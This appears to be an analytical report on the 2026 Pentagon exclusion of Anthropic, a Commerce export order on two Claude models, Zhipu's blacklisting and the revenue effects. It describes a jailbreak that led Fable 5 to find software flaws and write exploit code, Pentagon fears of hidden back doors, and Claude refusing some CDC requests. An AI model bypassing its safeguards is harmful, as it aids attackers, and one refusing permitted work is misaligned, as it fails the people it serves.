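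Zhipu can avoid part of this. It rents much of its computing, and the Entity List mainly restricts the delivery of chips to Zhipu, so a Chinese data centre that already owns American chips can usually still rent out time on them. In January 2026 the company also released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Its unlisted rivals can do both of these things and can also buy any American chips that Washington allows, so the listing puts Zhipu at a greater disadvantage each time Washington loosens its general export controls.

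## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: predicted and actual losses

Anthropic's own government blacklisted it, whereas Zhipu's home government wanted Zhipu to survive its blacklisting. In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief told a court under oath that the Pentagon's exclusion could cost the company billions of dollars that year, but over the following month its sales grew faster than before.

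### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding to fire.

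In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider rollout of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every limit with a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for buying AI, so the Pentagon was not singling Anthropic out at this stage.

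Amodei's emails to the Pentagon gave mostly practical reasons for refusing. He thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself, and he argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never foresaw. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, Anthropic would lose the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it and every other agency as partners. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth claimed in a post that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

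Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, telling customers that Hegseth had no authority to limit their other uses of Claude and declaring that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. A public pledge like that makes a later retreat more embarrassing, so it raised C, the term in the inequality for what Anthropic would lose by giving in. Amodei also knew that customers may leave a firm that yields, because he had done so himself. When the administration was pressing law firms in 2025, he cut ties with Skadden and Latham & Watkins after they made their deals.

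The formal notices were much narrower than the posts. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, one under each of the supply-chain-risk statutes, but did not receive the full written determination under section 4713 until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). In a memorandum on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. He also told officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts with defence suppliers.

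The Pentagon kept roughly to that schedule. In mid-June it announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven Smart System, the mission-control software the data company Palantir supplies to the armed forces.

Neither letter covered civilian agencies, but they acted within days based on Trump's post. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude, and the State Department messaged staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal sent the company stop-work orders.

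The break was never complete, though. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By mid-April, after a California injunction had suspended Trump's order, the press had reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. In June Hegseth was still boasting that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever".

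### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the case for exclusion in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that an AI model is a black box whose maker could build in hidden biases or back doors, and could try to disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The Pentagon could accept that risk only if it trusted the maker. He wrote that Anthropic had lost that trust by insisting on limits tighter than the law, seeking a role in approving operational decisions, using private negotiations for its own publicity, and questioning a use of Claude during active military operations. Hegseth relied on the first of these complaints in his letters to Congress. He wrote that the company's restrictions themselves brought national security risks into the supply chain, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

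In later written testimony, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told his side to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation. Government lawyers added that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

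Most of the government's case weakened in court. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the refusals. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that he had no objection to the operation. By August the government conceded that Claude as a technology was no riskier than any other developer's model. It still feared that Anthropic in particular might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

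The Pentagon's stronger argument is that a commander giving a lawful order has to know beforehand that the software will carry it out, and should not have to call a company for permission during a battle. This argument does not depend on any risk of sabotage. It is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is a much weaker reason to tell a shipbuilder what software its accountants may use, as Hegseth's post in effect did.

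It is unclear how much giving in would have protected Anthropic. The California court took one government filing to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion, because the fear of secret changes would have remained. If that is right, the threat gave the Pentagon little leverage. But Michael's "very close" email, sent the day after Hegseth signed the exclusion, suggests that a deal would have given Anthropic some protection. The court also thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

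### What Anthropic told the courts it would lose

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, gave the company's forecast of the damage in a sworn statement that The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces at length. Rao's team did not know how customers would interpret the government's actions, so it estimated the damage under several interpretations.

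| How customers read the government's actions | Anthropic's own estimate of the damage |
|---|---|
| They stop using Claude only in work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
| Defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon take the widest reading | 50–100% of the revenue from those customers |
| Every customer, weighted by how likely it is to take the widest reading | 2026 revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" |

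The last line adds up what each customer pays a year, weighted by its chance of dropping Claude. A hypothetical customer that pays $10 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of leaving would add $2 million. Anthropic chose the odds itself, in a statement written to win an injunction.

The Pentagon agreement could have brought in at most $100 million a year ($200 million over two years), and even the first line is at least double that. The rest presumably came from contractors, such as Palantir, that build Claude into what they sell the military. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion, the last line amounted to 11–26% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time, about $19 billion.

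Rao also worried about a spiral in which losing customers would drive away investors, and trouble raising money would drive away more customers. He told the court that Anthropic had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue over its commercial life, had spent over $10 billion on training and running models, and had needed more than $60 billion from investors. A developer that could not raise its next round could not train its next model, and Rao thought the damage would then be almost impossible to reverse.

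Anthropic had less evidence of losses that had already happened. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency with no connection to the dispute. A major investor had told Rao that the Pentagon was asking the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude, and that those companies had grown nervous. The court received this account secondhand. If it is accurate, officials were spreading doubt in a way that required no legal order and that contractors could not easily challenge.

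Anxious phone calls and one lost contract are weak evidence of widespread losses, but the court found it undisputed that many defence contractors had begun looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude before the injunction of 26 March. Trade associations for government contractors also described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships in a brief opposing the government's actions.

Semafor reported in March that Anthropic publicly insisted the move would have little impact on its business. That reassurance assumed a narrow reading of the law, while Rao's prediction of billions in losses assumed a broad one.

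### What happened to sales

The figures below come from Anthropic, directly or through the press. The April figure is from the Miami Herald's *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom*. The third-quarter revenue is from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus.

| When (2026 unless stated) | Run-rate revenue | Valuation by investors |
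|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| Early March, as the formal notices arrived | $19 billion | |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | |
| May | $47 billion | $965 billion |
| July to September | $67 billion (quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, times four) | |

The direct loss from the Pentagon agreement was small. Its two-year ceiling was about 1% of Anthropic's revenue run-rate in early March, and one year's share of that ceiling was about 0.2% of the run-rate in May.

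Growth did not slow after the exclusion either. Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose by roughly 40% a month between the end of 2025 and early March, and by roughly 50% in the month after the notices. Anthropic charges many customers by usage, so businesses that dropped Claude would have shown up in these figures within weeks.

The number of large customers also kept rising. Anthropic had 500 business customers spending at least $1 million a year at the end of February and more than 1,000 by 6 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from existing customers spending more, but growth across hundreds of sizeable companies is hard to reconcile with the idea that big businesses were generally leaving.

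None of this shows that the loss was zero. If the April run-rate would have been $33 billion without the exclusion, instead of $30 billion, Anthropic would be missing $3 billion a year in sales, well within Rao's "multiple billions". The only visible effect would be growth of 58% since early March instead of 74%, and nobody can forecast a company growing that fast closely enough to notice the difference. Kaspersky's lost customers were easy to see because the company's sales elsewhere were nearly flat.

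Rao's largest estimate was also never properly tested, because it assumed that the government's actions would stand, and the injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 exclusion after 27 days. The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force, and the Pentagon remained free to stop buying from Anthropic, so the outcome in the first line of the table is the one to compare with events. A loss of $500 million would be less than 2% of the roughly $28 billion that Anthropic took in between April and September, so it could easily have gone unnoticed outside the company.

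The direct loss in 2026 was probably smaller than that. The agreement with the Pentagon accounts for at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic gave up some of that voluntarily when Amodei offered, in *A statement from Dario Amodei*, to supply the armed forces at "nominal cost" while they switched. Lost sales through Palantir and other contractors would add to this. Together these suggest a loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, or under 1% of the year's revenue. This estimate is based on the contract's size and Rao's narrow case, and the sales to contractors are its least certain part.

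### What the growth figures could be hiding

A shortage of computing power may have kept Anthropic's spring figures healthy despite lost customers, since the company could sell the capacity they freed to somebody else. Rao described the chip deal that Anthropic confirmed with Broadcom and Google in April as a way to build the capacity its growth required, which suggests that capacity was tight. Under such a shortage, the loss of contractors would start to matter only once the company had computing power to spare.

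Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month, far below the pace of the spring. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users liked less than their predecessors or rivals, along with problems over how long Anthropic's Fable model retains customer data and perhaps a seasonal dip in use. The exclusion is a less likely cause, because it was five months old by then and the injunction had already lifted the widest restrictions. But if the absent defence contractors would have added 3% to sales, their absence reduced the quarter's sales by about $500 million, and the causes Mowshowitz lists would completely hide that loss.

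The dispute also brought in customers. Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States on 28 February, the day after the posts, ahead of ChatGPT, according to an article by Barbara Booth that LightSource republished. Free downloads earn little, and Booth thought Claude Code, the programming tool, mattered far more to revenue. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said in April that some business customers respected the company for standing by its principles. Smith had an interest in saying so, but Microsoft moved a lawsuit to a law firm that fought the administration, which shows that some companies do reward this kind of stand.

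Statements from contractors give a rough idea of where the losses fell. Palantir had to remove Claude from its Pentagon work, so Anthropic lost all of that business. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. This was less reassuring for Anthropic, since a customer that uses several models can quickly drop one. Microsoft, which sells far more to civilians than to the armed forces, kept Claude for everything outside its defence projects.

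A cleaner measurement would compare Anthropic's sales to companies with Pentagon contracts against its sales to similar companies without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending on Claude rose over the spring from 100 to 130 at the contractors and from 100 to 160 at the others. The contractors' spending would then be 19% lower than expected. If contractors made up 10% of sales, Anthropic would have lost roughly 2% of its revenue. The comparison would also remove the effects of the app-store publicity and the computing shortage, as long as both affected the two groups equally. Anthropic could make this comparison from its billing records. Rao's range of 50–100% for defence contractors was a forecast, made before any losses could be measured.

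### Investors

Rao's fear about fundraising turned out to be wrong, at least in 2026. One investor, the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, did abandon an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. But the firm is associated with the president's son Donald Trump Jr., so it had unusual reasons to avoid a quarrel with the White House, and its departure is weak evidence of how investors in general saw the risk.

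Other investors more than made up for the loss of 1789 Capital's planned investment. Rao said Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion by early March. By October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the total was $141 billion, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion. It therefore raised up to about $80 billion in the months after the exclusion. If 1789 Capital had planned to invest $500 million, a figure in the middle of the reported range, its stake would have been well under 1% of that amount.

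The valuation in the new funding round is harder to interpret. Investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May. At February's ratio, it would have been worth nearly $1.3 trillion in May. But investors usually pay a lower multiple for a larger company because less of its growth lies ahead, and Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled in three months. The lower ratio is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon dispute reduced the valuation, though the dispute could have reduced it by a few per cent.

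Suppliers of computing power also kept signing long contracts with Anthropic. Five weeks after the exclusion, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Broadcom said Anthropic's use of this capacity depended on its "continued commercial success". A careful supplier would include that condition for any young customer.

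Anthropic's biggest corporate backers were among the companies that Hegseth claimed to bind in his post. According to Anthropic's brief, Amazon's cloud division and Google are the only public companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic.

Anthropic generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, so it no longer depends on the next funding round to pay its bills. But it has also promised to spend far more than it has. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Mowshowitz counts total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The company made these commitments on the assumption that sales would keep growing. Losing a tenth of its revenue to a blacklist would therefore be much more dangerous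 now than in March, even though the Pentagon contract has become a negligible share of its revenue.

### The prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed its plans for an initial public offering in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It had applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT but left the price and date blank. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the offering as possibly the largest in history.

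The filing left the price blank, so it could not be used to check the private valuations. Even a flotation price would be only a rough check, because it would also reflect investors' views of AI shares in general and would not show how much they had deducted for the dispute with the government. In October, the closest thing to a daily price for Anthropic was on prediction markets, where people bet on the company's future value. The valuation implied by these bets fell by about 4% on the third-quarter revenue figure, according to Mowshowitz.

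The prospectus gives the company's latest account of its losses, written under different incentives from Rao's. A company selling shares would like to play down its troubles, but shareholders can sue it for leaving them out. In an earlier copy, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the Pentagon's exclusion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Lawyers use "may" routinely, but the word gives some information here. American regulators have fined companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true, so Anthropic would have been unwise to write "may" if it had seen material losses by the autumn. Most likely, seven months of exclusion had not caused a loss large enough to matter to an investor in a company of Anthropic's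 size.

The company warned about its reputation in stronger terms, telling investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. In October the outcome was still uncertain, with one court against the exclusion and another for it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Such protection could reduce the revenue Anthropic can rely on even if no customer leaves. In a hypothetical case, a bank that would have committed $10 million a year for three years might insist on the right to cancel at a month's notice if the government acts again. Anthropic would book the same sales if the bank stayed, but it could not count on the full $30 million when signing a lease for computing power.

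Anthropic also listed the risk that the government's view of the company or its technology could change again. An exclusion that costs a developer little while it lasts can still lead customers to plan for another, and the resulting losses would not appear in revenue until the government issued another order.

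## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's strongest models

Business Standard reported that Anthropic's prospectus also named the Commerce Department's export order of 12 June 2026 as a government action that could recur. Unlike the Pentagon's action, which had stopped some organisations from buying Claude, the order stopped Anthropic from selling its two strongest models. By that night, no customer anywhere could use them.

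Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks, among other things. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Both cost $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's answers), twice the price of Claude Opus, the next model down, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

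### How one letter took the models offline

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

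Lawyers call such a private notice an "is informed" letter, and the department can send one without first listing the company or publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick's department could therefore act alone and in a single day.

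To keep selling to Americans that evening, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality. If an American bank had 1,000 programmers, 80 of them on work visas, all using Fable 5 through the bank's own software, Anthropic would see requests from one corporate account and couldn't tell which came from the 80. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that automated agents and internal tools can also pass a foreign employee's request to a model without anyone logging in to it.

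Anthropic could probably have required business customers to certify who their users were and resumed sales to Americans within a few months. Its loss would then have shrunk from all sales of the two models to only those to foreign users. The order did the most damage in its first weeks, before anyone could build such a system.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied it to all foreigners. Serving a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" controlled technology to that person. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

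The department could reply that users can extract much of the technology through distillation, or training another model on the first one's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct software from the version that computers run, and the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in America as an export. Anthropic seems to have the better legal argument, but that was little help on a Friday evening, when a wrong guess could have led to prosecution.

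### The security concern and the dispute over it

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House. Kessler would not confirm this. He told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

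The administration also accused Anthropic of not taking the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" a problem that was "easily resolved".

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it on the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer could release a new model if regulators applied this standard to everyone.

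Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that rivals shared the problem. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Those are one party's own tests, but many independent experts took a similar view. By Sunday 14 June dozens of security executives had signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, and more than 80 eventually signed. They called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that one of them, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, said the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw.

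The tests and the letter show that the reported results were harmless, but not that the same trick could never have drawn out something worse. Anthropic says the technique only unlocked requests within a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which it blocks on purpose, and that nobody had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of attacks. The company also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is hard to reconcile with the judgement of the department's own experts.

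A ban on foreign users is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for American criminals. The ban fits better with another worry Semafor reported, that Chinese developers were distilling the model. But the department lifted the order after Anthropic patched the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak was at least a large part of the reason for the order.

Amazon's role also drew suspicion. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, but it also sells competing models. An analyst quoted by Roytburg thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Rivalry seems a weak explanation, since Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, and Amazon may just have found the results alarming. Some reports suggest Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to the White House,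 which would fit Sacks's account that Anthropic had a chance to act and didn't take it.

### What 18 days offline cost

Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion when Fable 5 came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. That is about $129 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. This figure is a ceiling, because Anthropic would have lost that much only if the order had stopped all its sales.

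Actual revenue gives a similar ceiling. Anthropic took in $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If sales grew steadily from one quarter to the next, the company was earning nearly $150 million a day in late June, which makes the ceiling about $2.6 billion.

The true loss was far smaller, because Claude Opus and the other older models stayed on sale and the new ones had been available for only three days. Monthly subscribers also kept paying unless they cancelled. The loss depends on the share of sales the two models would have won during those 18 days, and on how much of that money Anthropic still earned from customers who used its older models instead. The table applies three sets of guesses for these two quantities to the $2.3 billion.

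| Scenario | Share of sales the two models would have won | Part of that recovered through older models | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 75% | about $60 million |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | about $230 million |
| High | 40% | 25% | about $700 million |

The middle row's 50% is what Anthropic would recover if every customer made the same requests to Opus at half the price. Few businesses move most of their work to a new model in its first three weeks, so the high row is unlikely. The best guess seems to be a loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly a tenth of the ceiling. The lost profit was even smaller if Anthropic was short of computing power, as it certainly was in the following quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion renting more at short notice and high prices.

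Anthropic does not seem to have published its own figure, and no large customer seems to have announced leaving over the order. Anthropic's accounts show no obvious loss. All 18 days of the order fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew by about 144%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when both models were back. Some customers may have moved to rivals in June and stayed there, but price cuts and discounts alone reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months.

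Analysts worried more about a repeat than about lost sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its forecast of Anthropic's run-rate revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion after the order. Before the order, it saw a one-in-ten chance that the company would be worth less than $750 billion three months after its flotation. It lowered that threshold to $627 billion after the order, then raised it to about $720 billion when the department lifted the order. The order also led it to cut the probability of a flotation before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. These figures are one forecaster's judgements, and the feared delay did not happen. By FutureSearch's account, Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

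The closest thing to an event study is the price of a contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid that tracks the expected value of Anthropic's shares. Malwa reported in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* that the contract fell 3.7% on the news. A fall of that size from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May would be about $36 billion, some fifteen times the ceiling on lost sales. If the drop is meaningful, traders were pricing in future government orders. But the outstanding contracts were worth only $8.6 million, so a few traders could have moved the price.

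The part of the loss that outlasts the order, F in the inequality, will mostly come through contracts. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to demand the right to suspend payment or end the contract if a government takes a model offline, and to keep a substitute ready. A customer with a tested substitute can leave more easily for any reason.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had targeted.

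According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the two models and to tell the government about "any malicious activity". It also agreed to "work diligently" with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and later models. The detailed terms remain private.

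The first and third commitments required little new work from Anthropic. It was already looking for bypasses, and kept Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose, even though some customers disliked the retention. The company also already published reports on misuse threats, so telling officials about them mostly means telling them sooner.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It would probably have fixed the bypass anyway, because it updates these filters regularly. But the new filter also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, and customers had already complained that the old one was too strict. If Fable sales reach $10 billion a year and the filter wrongly diverts an extra 2% of that business to a model that costs half as much, Anthropic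 would lose about $100 million a year in sales, plus some goodwill. Without outside pressure, a company that thought the technique harmless might have chosen a narrower fix.

Anthropic's main concession was its promise about future releases. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and an executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. In its own post, the company offered early access to models and safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research. It might have offered most of this without pressure. But the executive order had explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing, whereas Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic therefore risks having the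 requirement reimposed if it withdraws from what had been a voluntary arrangement.

### Why it worked faster than the Pentagon's exclusion

The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic since March, but the company has not changed its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The export order led to an agreement in 18 days. By the estimates above, Anthropic lost about as much in those 18 days as the Pentagon's exclusion probably cost it directly in all of 2026, so its monthly loss from the order was more than ten times as large.

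The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic's private business only through other companies. Lawyers at Microsoft and Google read the law narrowly, and both firms kept selling Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Lutnick's export order required only Anthropic to comply, and its managers risked prosecution if it didn't. The order affected hospitals, banks and hobbyists with no connection to the government, regardless of how other companies interpreted it.

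Timing also mattered. The Pentagon relied on Claude, so it gave itself 180 days to remove it, and a judge suspended the broadest of the government's measures after 27 days. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the export order, and export law leaves companies little room to sue. The order also had no end date, so T in the inequality depended on the department's goodwill.

The loss would have grown quickly if the order had stayed in force, because developers earn an increasing share of their revenue from their newest models. If Fable and Mythos would otherwise have made up 60% of sales by the third quarter, and Anthropic had recovered half of that through Opus, it would have lost about $55 million a day, more than four times the middle estimate for June. Customers would also have had less reason to settle for Opus once rivals released better models. Anthropic's foreign engineers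 could not have worked with its best model, which would have slowed research on the next one.

The difference in speed is partly due to the demands. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits that it says its founders cared about most. The Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards and closer cooperation on testing, and Anthropic has long said governments should be able to block unsafe models. C in the inequality was therefore far smaller in June, and a firm may quickly accept a demand it has little objection to, even under a weak threat. So the episode doesn't show whether an export order, though a much heavier threat than Hegseth's, could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

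Lutnick's right to reimpose controls resembles the power the Commerce Department kept over ZTE, but it has no expiry date and no process for deciding whether Anthropic has broken its commitments. An analyst quoted in Oninvest's *The Anthropic case* thought a reversed order would do the company little harm, and that the serious risk was permanent oversight from Washington.

Other developers have noticed the order. Kessler told Congress that any company tempted to ignore the June executive order now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. In late June, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The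 company might have agreed even without Anthropic's example.

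## Effects on suppliers, contractors, rivals and the government itself

A blacklist changes the behaviour of many companies it does not name, and some of these side effects strengthen the government's threats. If contractors over-comply, the named firm loses more each month, and if its rivals fear the same treatment, the government can win concessions without issuing a second order. Other side effects weaken its threats, because a government that has hurt its own companies or armed forces has more reason to hesitate next time.

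### Contractors and exporters that went further than the order

Within a week of Hegseth's post, some defence technology companies were telling their staff to stop using Claude. Alexander Harstrick, who runs the defence investment fund J2 Ventures, said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes him as saying that most of them hold large defence contracts and so interpret the requirements very strictly.

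Only part of this was over-compliance. A contractor that removes Claude from military systems is doing what the formal exclusion required. The ten companies went further mainly by acting before anyone had settled what the exclusion covered. For Claude, the evidence of wider over-compliance consists of cases like these, the certification forms that Mayer Brown described, and the partner that dropped Claude from work for the Food and Drug Administration. This evidence shows that over-compliance happened, but not how often.

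*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured over-compliance among American exporters whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. These suppliers had to stop selling controlled goods to the listed customers, but they also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often than they otherwise would have, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. The increase in ended relationships is from a low base, since the affected suppliers ended about one relationship with an unlisted customer every two years.

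These exporters had good reason to be careful, because the department can hold a supplier liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed firm. Some probably also expected more of their customers to be listed. This extra caution helps Washington by harming Chinese industry more than the lists require, but American exporters lose the sales.

### Rivals that accepted "any lawful use"

By May 2026 eight American companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the condition Anthropic had refused.

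| Company | When it agreed (2026) | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | By 23 February | "All lawful use" |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended by 2 March | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and use through the cloud only |
| Google | Late April | "Lawful operational use" |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | By 1 May | "Lawful operational use" |

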